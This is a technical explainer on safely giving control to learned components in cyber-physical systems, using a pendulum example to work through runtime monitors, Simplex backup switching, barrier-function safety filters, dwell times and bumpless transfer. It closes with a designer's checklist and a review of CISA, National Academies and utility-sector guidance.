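| *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, simulated robots | 94.1% of runs on one set of tasks | 8.2% of successful runs | On another set, 48% of failures flagged before the shortest successful run would have ended |
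| Lin and colleagues, simulated car with missing laser readings | 94% of violations | 24% of alarms | 4.75 steps ahead, out of a possible 5 |

The false-alarm rates cannot be ranked because they have different denominators. They also depend on conditions staying similar. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, the rate rose to between 19% and 37% when several kinds of drift occurred together.

Studies also measure delay differently. The surgical-robot study counts a failure as detected if the alarm comes at any time after the failure began. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a language model to determine when each failure began. It divides the delay by the length of the run and averages it over detected failures only, so a monitor that misses the hardest cases can look faster. By this measure, one earlier monitor raised its alarms on unfamiliar tasks an average of 27% of a run's length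 after the failure began.

### What monitors miss

Inputs can look ordinary even when the physics or the timing has changed. In one of Mittag and colleagues' tests, the readings arrived up to ten steps late. Each late reading was a normal state, so density scores could not detect the fault, and even the best detector ranked only 70% of cases correctly. They added this delay to recorded flights, so the controller never reacted to it. In a real feedback loop, a long enough delay would make the motion unusual, but by then the system might be close to instability.

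A fault that appeared only when the main engine fired was even harder to detect. The best detector ranked 64% of cases correctly and never raised an alarm before the end of a run.

Slow changes give small residuals at every step. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes how residual detectors catch sudden jumps in a drone's sensor readings but miss a slow drift until the accumulated error affects the estimated state. CUSUM should suit gradual changes, but only those that exceed its allowance. In Mittag and colleagues' gradual-drift test, the top-ranked detector took 326 of the 334 steps to raise an alarm, and the fastest took 81.

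A monitor can also share a faulty sensor with the controller. Suppose the pendulum's tilt sensor slowly drifts until its reading is wrong by 0.02 rad (1.1°). The residual test cannot distinguish this error from a wind torque of 0.2 N·m, which the contract permits. The rod settles at 1.8° while the sensor reads 0.7°, and the monitor raises no alarm. A second, independent tilt sensor would let the monitor detect that the two readings disagree but, as on Schiaparelli, not determine which one was wrong.

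### Unusual, wrong or dangerous

An alarm about an unusual input does not show that the output is wrong or that the system is in danger. Suppose a network trained on tilts of up to 2.9° controls the pendulum.

| Situation | Input unusual? | Command wrong? | System in danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod at rest at 5°, and the network commands the correct torque | Yes | No | No |
| Upright rod, and a single command has the wrong sign | No | Yes | No |
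| Rod at rest at 15°, and the network commands full torque inwards | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rod at rest at 2°, but a damaged motor delivers at most 0.3 N·m | No | No | Yes |

Lin and colleagues used a simulated pole balanced on a cart to show that unfamiliar motion is not always unsafe. They trained a small network to balance the pole, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. For many settings, the motion became very unlike the training data, but the pole stayed within its limits. The network controlled the pole well when its mass changed, but less well under stronger gravity. A monitor that stopped the system for every unfamiliar motion would often have stopped it unnecessarily.

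Some monitors therefore filter the anomalies they detect. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) detects anomalies with a conformal threshold, then uses a model that interprets images and text to discard harmless ones, such as an irrelevant change in the scene.

In *Qualitative Monitoring of the Consequences of AI Solutions in Safety-Critical Systems*, Tappe, Kelm and colleagues predict danger directly for the life-support system of the space station's Columbus module. They describe each quantity only as low, normal or high, and as rising, steady or falling. Their program works out which states could follow a proposed change and flags those that would exceed a limit. This needs no detailed simulation, but engineers must have listed the right relations between the quantities.

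Lin and colleagues' monitor predicts a car's path over the next five steps and calculates its smallest distance from any obstacle. It raises an alarm if that distance, minus a conformal allowance for error, falls below the safety limit. The monitor detects danger rather than unfamiliar conditions, but it assumes error-free knowledge of the map, the car's state and every obstacle. If the car failed to recognise a line of cones, the monitor would calculate a safe distance and raise no alarm.

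## Handing control to a learned component and taking it back

A monitor can only raise an alarm. To keep the pendulum upright, another controller then has to take over while the rod is still in the recoverable set. Engineers mainly use either a switch that replaces the learned controller with a backup or a safety filter that alters individual commands. Both need a limit at which they override the learned controller, and that limit depends on how quickly the rest of the system can respond.

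### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has three parts: a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simpler backup controller that engineers have analysed thoroughly, and a decision module that chooses between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), it was originally designed for safely testing and updating complex control software on running machines, not for neural networks.

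*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), by one of the idea's inventors, explains it with a sorting program. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complex to verify, but a slow one has been proved correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items, and then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct and usually fast.

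A control command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha therefore checks the state it would lead to. The machine may carry out an odd, wasteful or even wrong command if the backup could still recover from the resulting state. The switching rule depends on the backup's region of attraction, so engineers don't have to analyse the network.

*Model Predictive Real-Time Monitoring of Linear Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) summarises the original version. Engineers start from a linear model with a saturating actuator, then compute a backup controller and an ellipsoid inside its region of attraction. The complex controller runs while the state is well inside the ellipsoid, and the backup takes over when the state is about to leave. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (Damare, Roy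 and colleagues, 2022) instead derives the switching condition from a barrier certificate, a function that proves the backup keeps the machine safe.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal controller is sophisticated and was new when the aircraft was designed. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary controller can stabilise. Neither controller is learned, so the example supports the pattern but not its use with neural networks.

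Simplex works only if three further conditions hold, and Sha wants engineers to verify them. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the backup or the decision module, the backup must run on time, and the backup must work correctly despite every fault the design is meant to cover.

### The pendulum's switching threshold

Suppose the learned controller fails in the worst way, by pushing the rod outwards with the full 2 N·m, and τ seconds pass before the backup acts. During that time the unstable part of the motion, z, grows from its initial value z₀ to

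z(τ) = z₀·e^(pτ) + 0.204·(e^(pτ) − 1), with p = 3.13 per second.

The backup can recover the rod only if z(τ) is below 0.204. Solving for the initial value gives the switching threshold:

|z| < 0.204·(2e^(−pτ) − 1).

| Time before the backup acts (τ) | Switch while \|z\| is below | Tilt of a resting rod |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.191 rad | 11.0° |
| 0.05 s | 0.145 rad | 8.3° |
| 0.1 s | 0.094 rad | 5.4° |
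| 0.2 s | 0.014 rad | 0.8° |
| 0.22 s or more | no threshold works | – |

The time τ runs from the first wrong command to the backup's first correct one, and includes detection, the rest of the control period, computing and any delay in the motor. With the residual test that took 0.14 s to detect a failed motor, the threshold would be only 0.059 rad (3.4°). It is therefore better for a decision module to check z directly in every control period than to wait for evidence that the network is giving wrong commands.

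The decision module can also check each command before the motor receives it. With a control period of 10 ms, the next value of z is about 1.032 z + 0.0032 u. If z is 0.195 rad, full torque outwards would take it to 0.208, so the decision module rejects the command. Full torque inwards would leave z just below 0.195, so the learned controller may stay in control. A fixed threshold of 0.191 rad would already have removed the learned controller. The advantage over the fixed threshold depends on how accurately the model predicts z.

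Errors in the estimated state also lower the threshold. If the estimated speed can be wrong by 0.1 rad/s, z can be wrong by 0.032 rad, so for a τ of 0.1 s the switch must happen at an estimated z of 0.062 rad instead of 0.094 rad.

The decision module also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it did so as soon as z fell below the threshold, a bad learned controller could push z back above it, and control would pass back and forth many times a second. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, using a stricter limit for the return than for the takeover. Nesti and colleagues calculate an "instability index" that is 0 at the target and 1 at the edge of the backup's ellipsoid. The backup takes over at 1 and returns control at 0.1. Since the index grows with the square of the distance, 0.1 is about a third of the way from the target to the edge.

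### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between the learned controller and the motor and changes a command only as far as safety requires. Most filters use a control barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In every control period, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the learned one that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x),

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. On the boundary, h is zero and may not fall at all, so the state cannot cross. To qualify as a control barrier function, h must leave at least one permitted command at every point of the safe set.

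For the pendulum, take the safe set in which |z| is at most 0.19 rad. On the side where z is positive, h = 0.19 − z, and the inequality becomes

u ≤ 3.13·α·(0.19 − z) − 9.81 z.

With an illustrative α of 10 per second, the limit has no effect at small z, because it is above what the motor can deliver. At a z of 0.10 rad, the learned controller may push outwards with at most 1.84 N·m. At 0.15 rad it must push inwards with at least 0.22 N·m, and at 0.19 rad with at least 1.86 N·m. At 0.15 rad, the filter would therefore replace a command of 1 N·m outwards with 0.22 N·m inwards, but leave a command of 0.5 N·m inwards unchanged.

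If the boundary were set at 0.25 rad, the inequality would require 2.45 N·m there, which the motor cannot supply, so the filter would have no solution where one is most needed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the risks of barrier-function filters and describes constructing a valid barrier function for a nonlinear machine with limited actuators as an open problem.

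The inequality also assumes that the command can change continuously. If the pendulum's control period were 0.1 s, the filter would allow an outward torque of 1.84 N·m when z was 0.10 rad. The motor would hold that torque for the whole period, and z would reach 0.206 rad. The rod could then no longer be recovered, even though every command had passed the check. The same filter works with a period of 10 ms.

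Simplex needs less computing than a filter in each control period, because its decision module mostly checks whether a state belongs to a set calculated in advance, whereas a filter has to solve an optimisation problem. The problem is quick to solve if the command enters the machine's equations linearly, as it does for the pendulum, but otherwise it may be hard to guarantee that the solver finishes on time. Jäger and colleagues also warn of chattering near the boundary, where small changes of state turn the constraint on and off, which wears out the actuators.

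A third option is to blend the two controllers' commands, gradually giving the backup more weight near the boundary. This is smoother, but it can fail when the commands oppose each other. If the learned controller commands 2 N·m outwards, the backup commands 2 N·m inwards and each has half the weight, the motor applies no torque and the rod keeps falling.

### How switching can destabilise a machine

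Two controllers that are each stable can be unstable in alternation. Suppose a machine has two state variables, and its state x obeys x' = Ax under the learned controller and x' = Bx under the backup, with

A = [−1, 10; −100, −1] and B = [−1, 100; −10, −1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i, so under either controller the state spirals in to zero, making a quarter turn every 0.05 s. But the spirals have different shapes. The first is about three times as tall as it is wide, and the second is three times as wide as it is tall.

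The state starts on the horizontal axis at a distance of 1 from the origin, with the first controller active. A quarter turn later, it is on the vertical axis at a distance of √10·e^(−0.05) = 3.0. If the second controller now takes over, the next quarter turn brings the state back to the horizontal axis and triples its distance from the origin again. Switching controllers at every axis makes this distance grow 82-fold in a fifth of a second. With the controllers in the opposite order, the distance would shrink by a factor of three every quarter turn.

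Requiring each controller to stay in charge for a minimum time, called the dwell time, prevents this growth. Under either controller, the state after t seconds is at most √10·e^(−t) times its initial size. This factor falls below 1 after 1.15 s, so with a dwell time of 1.2 s, the state is always smaller when a controller hands over than when it took charge, whatever the order and timing of the switches.

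In a Simplex design, however, only the backup can have a minimum dwell time, because it must be free to take over from the learned controller at any moment. The backup must then stay on long enough to cancel the worst growth under both controllers, a factor of 10, which takes 2.3 s. After every intervention, even one triggered by a false alarm, the machine runs without its better controller for at least that long.

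Dwell times are unnecessary if engineers can find a common Lyapunov function, a single quantity that falls under both controllers. No such function exists for the two matrices, since some sequences of switches make the state grow. Jäger and colleagues use a common Lyapunov function to justify returning control as soon as their robot is close to its path. Their function covers the backup controller on paths of different curvature, but nobody has proved that it also falls under the learned controller. The decision module's continued checking protects the robot after the handover. A bad learned controller might still cause an endless cycle of takeovers and returns, in which the robot stays safe but makes poor progress.

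### Bumpless transfer

A switch can also cause a jolt if the new controller's first command differs greatly from the old one's last command. Controllers with memory are especially prone to this. Suppose the pendulum's backup includes an integral term I, which adds up the tilt over time to cancel a steady wind:

u = −25.81 θ − 8 θ' − I, where I grows by 20 N·m per second for each radian of tilt (an illustrative figure).

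Suppose the learned controller deliberately holds the rod at 0.02 rad (1.1°) for 10 s. If the backup's program keeps running in the background, its integral term reaches 4 N·m, twice what the motor can deliver. When the backup takes over, it commands full torque, even though the rod is almost upright and in no danger. The rod swings through upright to the other side and is beyond recovery in less than half a second.

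Bumpless transfer avoids this by adjusting the inactive controller's memory so that its output matches the command the motor is receiving. Holding the rod at 0.02 rad takes 0.20 N·m inwards, so the program keeps the integral term I at −0.32 N·m to make the backup's output the same. After the switch, the integral brings the rod smoothly upright.

Matching the incoming controller's first command to the outgoing controller's last one suits planned switches and the return of control, but it is dangerous in an emergency. If the learned controller has just been pushing outwards with 2 N·m, the backup would start by continuing that push. In an emergency, the backup's integral should instead start from zero or from a separate estimate of the wind, and the machine has to tolerate the resulting jolt.

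### Filtering the command or the target

In a layered system, engineers must also choose whether a filter acts on the motor command or on the planner's target. Takayama and colleagues chose the target to protect the contract between the layers. If the filter acts on the command instead, the planner's assumption and the lower layer's guarantee both depend on the filter, so engineers can no longer check the layers separately.

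Without a filter, the pendulum's rod comes within 2% of a new target in about 1.5 s, and the supervisor's contract relies on this. A barrier-function filter that keeps z below 0.06 rad, with a cautious α of 1 per second, slows the response. If the supervisor changes the target from upright to 0.05 rad, 19% of the change still remains after 1.5 s. The controller and the filter are both working as designed, but the supervisor's model is wrong. The intervention was also unnecessary, because z would have peaked at just over 0.05 rad without the filter.

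With an α of 5, the filter would not have interfered with this movement. The problem arises only when a filter acts during ordinary operation, which careful tuning can make rare. Even then, the planner's model holds only while the filter is inactive, so someone has to work out the conditions under which it stays inactive and add them to the contract.

The reference governor that Takayama and colleagues use moves the target at a speed proportional to a safety margin. The margin is Γ − V, where V measures the tracking error and Γ is the largest value of V at which all the limits are certain to hold. In their simulated power system, V peaked at 5.73 while Γ never fell below 12.1, so the target never had to stop. The governor leaves the lower-level controller unchanged, so the controller's existing proofs remain valid and a company can keep a controller it already trusts.

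A governor slows the response. If it moves the pendulum's target by at most 0.05 rad per second (an illustrative value), the rod takes 2.1 s instead of 1.5 s to come within 2% of a target 0.05 rad away, and the supervisor has to wait 0.6 s longer between changes. Near a limit, the governor may stop the target altogether, leaving the machine safe but no longer approaching its goal.

The choice also depends on which part of the system is learned. If the planner is learned and the lower controller is well understood, filtering the target keeps the planner's mistakes from reaching the motor. If the network commands the motor directly, filtering the target is useless, because there is no trustworthy component between the network and the motor. Engineers then have to filter the command or switch controllers, and accept that the planner's model will sometimes be wrong.

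### Tests on a pendulum and two ground robots

Nesti and colleagues built Simplex systems for a real Furuta pendulum and a small rover. Both used a hypervisor, which divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, to keep the learned controller apart from the backup controller and the decision module. The learned controller could not access the motors directly.

The pendulum's network had 128 hidden neurons and was trained in simulation. The decision module ran every 2 ms and the control program every 4 ms. When someone pushed the rod hard, the network's response drove the pendulum towards instability. The backup took over and restored stability, and the network then resumed control. The decision module also checks that the network's outputs arrive on time. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip to the network took 3.98 ms, leaving only 0.02 ms of the 4 ms period.

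A network and a laser scanner guided the rover along corridors at up to 1 m/s. The rover's backup limited its speed in two zones around obstacles and stopped it in a third. When a cardboard box landed in front of the rover, the backup sent the stop command within the scanner's 100 ms period. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover swerved more than usual, but the speed limits took effect and it finished the course without a collision.

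Each of these demonstrations covered a single situation, and the pendulum design had a known gap. Nesti and colleagues write that a guarantee would require the decision module to predict the state one step ahead, since one bad command could carry the rod out of the region before the next check. They left out this prediction to save computing time and because the problem never occurred in their tests. The ellipsoid is also much smaller than the true region, which gave them a margin they did not measure.

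Jäger and colleagues did include a prediction, and their results show how much it matters. Their wheeled robot, intended to deliver parcels, had to stay within 1 m of its path, and its decision module ran every 50 ms. They simulated 4,000 runs with the same equations they had used to calculate the backup's region. Looking one step ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit. It strayed at most 0.98 m from its path, even though a fault reversed the steering for three seconds of each run.

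One step was far too little on the real robot. The table combines results from the circular test drives with injected faults, for each of two backups alone and for both together.

| Look-ahead | Backup interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (1 step) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s (5 steps) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s (10 steps) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
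| 0.75 s (15 steps) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations omitted wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits. By the time they predicted that the robot would leave the backup's region, it was too late to bring the real robot back. A longer look-ahead compensates for the missing effects by triggering the switch earlier, but the right length came from tests, not from the proof. Jäger and colleagues want to replace this tuning by adding the missing effects to the model.

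With a 0.5 s look-ahead, all three violations occurred when both backups were available, and Jäger and colleagues trace them to switching to the faster backup during a recovery. Each backup had its own certified region, and neither violated the limit when used alone with that look-ahead.

A neural network trained to imitate a human driver then drove the robot around an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 s. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, and the backup intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 s. This count excludes interventions at the start and end of the track, which the team attributed to jumps in the planned path. The decision module took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

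Three runs show that the system can work, but they are too few to estimate how often it would fail. There were no violations in the 70 interventions, but even if these were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 4%.

### The cost of switching early

Critics of Simplex object that cautious switching wastes the learned controller's ability. On the pendulum, a takeover time of 0.2 s confines the learned controller to tilts below 0.8°, although the motor can recover a rod at rest from tilts of up to 11.7°. Because the learned controller never runs near that limit, it can't be shown to perform better there.

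Part of this loss comes from crude estimates of the backup's region, and better calculation can recover it. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) combined regions calculated in advance with a quick reachability calculation during operation. On an inverted pendulum with a saturating motor, the usable region was 227% larger than with the earlier method.

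Jäger and colleagues calculate a separate region for each range of path curvature and use only those that apply to the next few seconds of driving. A robot on a straight road then doesn't have to allow for a sharp bend. They also let the decision module choose between two backups. In simulation, a backup then took over at an average deviation of 0.44 m, a modest gain over 0.39 m with the faster backup alone.

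Engineers can also limit the damage the learned controller can do. If the electronics restrict it to 1 N·m and leave the full 2 N·m to the backup, the pendulum's threshold for a takeover time of 0.2 s rises from 0.014 to 0.062 rad (3.5°). This gives the learned controller more than four times the range, so it is the better design for a task that needs gentle movements over a wide range.

A backup controller's interventions can also help train the learned controller. *Physics-model-guided Control Policy Learning in CPS*, from the Technical University of Munich, describes a design in which the learned controller keeps learning on the real machine, while the backup both takes over and corrects unsafe learning. The group has tested it on a pole on a cart, two four-legged robots and a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. If the learned controller improves, the backup should need to intervene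 less often, but every update makes earlier tests of the controller less relevant.

### When the backup fails too

The backup controller also has a region of operation, and the switching threshold is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. A steady wind that pushes the pendulum outward with a torque of w N·m lowers the threshold by w/9.81 rad. With a takeover time of 0.1 s, a torque of 0.5 N·m lowers it from 0.094 to 0.043 rad (2.5°). If the designers ignored the wind, the decision module would switch too late for the backup to keep the pendulum from falling.

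Damage to the machine can also shrink the range of states from which the backup controller can recover. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha's *RSimplex* notes that a physical failure can change the dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works, and proposes a version that handles both physical and software failures. If damage limits the pendulum's motor to 0.3 N·m, the backup can recover a resting rod from no more than 1.8°. A decision module that still uses the undamaged limit of 5.4° would not switch to the backup at 3°, even though the backup could no longer recover the rod from there. Simplex therefore still needs monitors that check whether the physical model holds, although it does not need one for the network.

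Chen and Sankaranarayanan instead ask whether any permitted command could still keep the machine safe against all disturbances within their stated range. An alarm from their monitor means that no backup could guarantee safety. Without an alarm, the installed backup may still fail, because it may be less capable than the best possible controller.

Like a monitor, a backup is little help if it shares a faulty sensor with the learned controller. On the Furuta pendulum, the network, the backup and the decision module all used the same two angle sensors, and on the rover they all used the same laser scanner. Nesti and colleagues had good reason to choose the scanner for the safety functions, because it measures distance directly and doesn't need learned software to interpret an image. But if the scanner misses an obstacle, none of the three parts can detect it.

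If the pendulum's tilt sensor sticks at zero while the rod leans, the decision module leaves the learned controller in charge. Switching to the backup would not help, because it would command almost no torque.

A small, bounded sensor error only lowers the threshold, but to handle larger errors, the backup and the decision module need a sensor separate from the learned controller's. The backup can then correct a fault in the learned controller's sensor as it would any other mistake by that controller. But the backup's sensor could fail unnoticed during months of normal operation, so the system has to compare the two sensors regularly and stop relying on the backup when they disagree.

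## Questions to settle before a learned component is given control

Designers have to examine the complete system before they hand over control. No test of a single part would have revealed that the whole rover depended on one laser scanner. Mertoguno and colleagues say designers should first understand the boundary of each model, the interactions among models, the right place for machine learning, and the effects to expect and measure in the physical world. These four topics break down into about nine questions on a real design.

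Three documents describe much of the evidence a designer can ask for. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint advice from nine government agencies in seven countries, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical processes. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, is written for electricity companies. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is a report by a committee of US experts.

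### Nine questions and the evidence that answers them

1. Which layer will the component work in, and what will it do there? A diagram of every signal it receives and sends answers this. The designer also needs a reason to use learning at all. Mertoguno and colleagues find statistical problems easier to solve with statistics and logical problems easier to solve with logic, and CISA wants companies to check first whether an established technology would do.
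2. Does a single error matter? If only the average counts, an error rate from tests is enough. Otherwise the designer has to calculate how long the machine can tolerate the worst output the component could produce.
3. What is the region of operation of every model the component touches? For the physics and the controller, the evidence is a calculated or measured boundary. For the component, it is an error rate for each kind of situation. The National Academies describe a catalogue of scenarios with different accuracy targets, because training that minimises the average error tends to sacrifice rare cases.
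4. What does the component assume of the adjoining layers, and what does it deliver to them? The answer is a contract with numbers in it, including the timing condition between a planner and the layer below.
5. What is its worst-case delay? Engineers measure this from sensor to motor, on the final hardware and under full load. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a program that has to adjust a battery within one second, although its data takes five seconds to arrive. Speeding up the model would not help there.
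6. How will the system detect that the component has left its region, and how quickly? Tests with deliberate faults in the running loop give the detection rate, the false alarms per hour and the delay.
7. What takes over, and from which states? The evidence is the backup's region of attraction and a switching threshold that allows for the takeover time.
8. What effect should people be able to measure in the physical world? The designer writes down a prediction before installation. In CISA's fictional example, a maintenance program for a generator has to detect likely failures 30 days ahead and reduce downtime by 25%.
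9. Who may change the model, and what will they test again? A list of access rights and a list of repeat tests answer this. Mertoguno and colleagues would permit new controller software on a ship only in maintenance mode, and they suggest multi-factor authentication for such updates.

Later answers depend on earlier ones. For example, setting a switching threshold requires knowing the delay. A change to the model can reopen any of the questions. Together, the answers can form a safety case, a document that supports every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of this approach.

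### What tests can and cannot establish

If single errors matter, ordinary test results are far from enough. The National Academies cite an image classifier that mislabels 3% of the pictures in a well-known benchmark, whereas a common baseline for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is rough, since the first rate is per picture and engineers usually state the second per hour of operation. But the gap is so wide that they do not expect existing learning methods to close it alone, so the rest of the system has to catch the errors.

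Extra sensors help only if they fail separately. If six detectors each missed 3% of obstacles, independently of one another, together they would miss fewer than one in a billion. But fog degrades every camera at once, so a sixth camera adds little. The committee suggests radar and lidar, which can work when cameras fail.

A detector that checks whether a system is still inside its region of operation can have the same weakness as the learned component it protects. The National Academies describe a driver-assistance system that may run only on freeways, by day and in good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a freeway, but the system has to recognise fog with a camera, and a learned fog detector makes mistakes too. Engineers train such a detector on examples of the ways the system could leave its region. The committee concedes that nobody can check before deployment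 whether those examples vary in all the ways that matter.

A network can also pass a test for the wrong reason. One system learned to tell bears from dogs by the snow in the background. Engineers can find such shortcuts by changing the backgrounds and checking whether the answers change. The committee also wants a separate team to specify and collect the test data, because a team that forgot to include bears without snow in the training data would probably leave them out of the test data too.

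### Three placements on the pendulum

A neural network in the pendulum's control system could choose the target tilt, estimate the rod's state from camera images, or command the motor. The table gives the main answers for each use, assuming calm air and a motor that responds instantly. The figures are illustrative.

| | Supervisor that only sets the target | Estimator of the rod's state | Direct torque controller with a backup |
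|---|---|---|---|
| Worst effect of a lasting fault | The rod holds a wrong tilt of up to 0.05 rad | The controller pushes the rod over | The network pushes the rod over, unless the backup acts in time |
| Region | Targets within 0.05 rad of upright | Estimated z below 0.149 rad | z below 0.094 rad |
| Worst-case delay | Any, since the old target stays in force | 60 ms | 0.1 s until the backup acts |
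| Detection | Compare each target with fixed limits | Compare with a second sensor | Check z every 10 ms |
| What takes over | The last accepted target | A simpler estimator that uses the second sensor | The backup controller |

The supervisor is the easiest to approve because a short program can reject any target beyond 0.05 rad, any change above 0.08 rad, and any change within 1.5 s of the last one. Even random outputs from the network would then not endanger the rod. Since the safety argument does not depend on the network, a new version needs testing only for how well it does its task.

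The regions of the neighbouring models still need checking. With a motor time constant of 50 ms, the rod survives a 0.31 s computer interruption starting at up to 3.8° in calm air, so targets of up to 0.05 rad (2.9°) are safe. In a wind of 0.2 N·m, the limit is 2.7° and the wind holds the rod 0.7° from its target, which leaves 1.9° for the supervisor after rounding. In a wind of 0.5 N·m, no target is safe, because the wind alone holds the rod at 1.8° and the limit is 0.9°. The company would have to add an integral term to the controller or shorten the recovery, and it could not have learned this by testing the supervisor.

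A wrong estimate can do as much harm as a wrong motor command, even though the estimator looks safer than a network that commands the motor. If the estimate freezes at 0.08 rad, the controller applies full torque in the opposite direction, and even an upright rod is beyond recovery 0.22 s later, just as with a faulty direct controller.

The estimator's output is 60 ms late. Without correction, z grows by a factor of 1.21 in that time, so control has to start while the true value of z is below 0.169 rad. The estimate may be wrong by 0.02 rad, so it has to be below 0.149 rad when control starts. Every later correction is also 60 ms late, and this delay has to be less than the delay margin of 0.157 s. A motor time constant of 50 ms reduces the limit on the estimate to 0.126 rad and the delay margin to 0.116 s.

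Changes to the estimator need to be checked for delay as well as accuracy. Suppose retraining halves the estimator's error to 0.01 rad, but the larger network takes 100 ms to run. Someone comparing only accuracy would choose the new version. With a control period of 10 ms, and commands that take effect one period after the measurement, the program adds another 15 ms of delay on average. The total of 115 ms is only 1 ms below the 116 ms margin, so the loop is close to instability.

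A constant estimator error of 0.02 rad makes the rod settle 0.032 rad from its target. An independent angle gauge would show this within seconds, even though the estimator's output looks normal.

With a direct controller, the hardest questions are about the backup. The threshold of 0.094 rad already allows for the worst command, so retraining the network doesn't change it, provided that the backup stays isolated from the new version. The company does have to measure the 0.1 s takeover time by deliberately causing faults. The number of takeovers per hour measures how well the network performs, and a rise after an update is a reason to go back to the old version.

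Approving components separately can miss their combined effect. If the company installs both the estimator and the direct controller, the decision module receives z 60 ms late, so the time before the backup acts rises from 0.1 to 0.16 s. The threshold falls to 0.043 rad, and subtracting the estimator's error of 0.02 rad leaves 0.023 rad (1.3°), a quarter of the value with the direct controller alone.

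### What official guidance asks

CISA sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, which divides an industrial plant into levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervision at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The levels help a company decide which networks to connect, but they do not determine how quickly an error does harm.

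Stewart and colleagues come closer to answering that question. They judge each use by its availability, accuracy and delay, and by the consequences of a failure. A fallen power line has to be detected quickly, before it starts a fire, whereas grid planning can tolerate a slow answer. Their ratings are colours from green to red, so an engineer still has to work out the tolerable delay in seconds.

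They also rate the consequences of not using AI. Autonomous grid control has the highest consequence rating if the AI fails or someone manipulates it, and a moderate one if a company does not adopt it. For fault location, the consequence rating is moderate to high with AI and high without it. The ratings are qualitative, but they make a better case for AI that finds faults than for AI that controls the grid by itself.

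CISA advises companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Human approval works only if there is time for it. Wrong torque puts the upright pendulum beyond recovery in 0.22 s, about as long as a person takes to react. An operator could approve a new target, but not check each estimate or torque command.

In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi stopped, but then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) notes that remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre ended. Human oversight could have helped only if the taxi had stayed still until someone had looked.

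CISA wants every process that uses AI to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that trigger the change. It also warns that operators may lose the manual skills they would then need. Stewart and colleagues recommend an off-switch, a rule-based backup for when the model's reported confidence is low, and a watchdog program that monitors input data and processing time. The National Academies describe a milder response, in which a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and move closer until it recognises the object.

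The right fallback depends on whether the system has a safe state. Californian utilities cut power to some lines in high winds and drought because an outage is less harmful than a wildfire. Switching off the pendulum's motor doesn't make it safe, because the rod falls. CISA leaves safe states to each sector's own procedures. It gives no method for calculating the states from which a fallback still works or how soon the fallback must act, so a company could follow all of CISA's advice on fallback and still switch too late.

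CISA's firmest warning is about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They can invent plausible but false information, and their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs. The National Academies also judge that large general-purpose models fall short of safety standards, partly because tracing an error to its cause is virtually impossible. But they see a use for language models in translating requirements from ordinary language into formal specifications.

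The committee's report describes the technology at the end of 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. They now give fewer false answers, which weakens one objection, but this does not set an upper limit on their delay or make their errors traceable. Language models fit more easily where a person stands between the model and the equipment. For example, Stewart and colleagues report that Dairyland Power Cooperative, a US electricity supplier, has a private generative model that field inspectors can consult through augmented-reality glasses.

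### Which duties are binding

All of this guidance is voluntary. CISA says so, and the National Academies only advise. NERC's November 2024 paper on AI in real-time grid operations is also guidance, unlike NERC's reliability standards, which are mandatory. Stewart and colleagues report no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector, and expect standards to fall behind adoption.

Existing rules still apply to a system with a learned component. For example, NERC's cybersecurity standards restrict the grid data that a company may put in a public cloud, which limits where a model can run. Regulators can also act after deployment, as they did with Waymo's recall and California's freeway ban.

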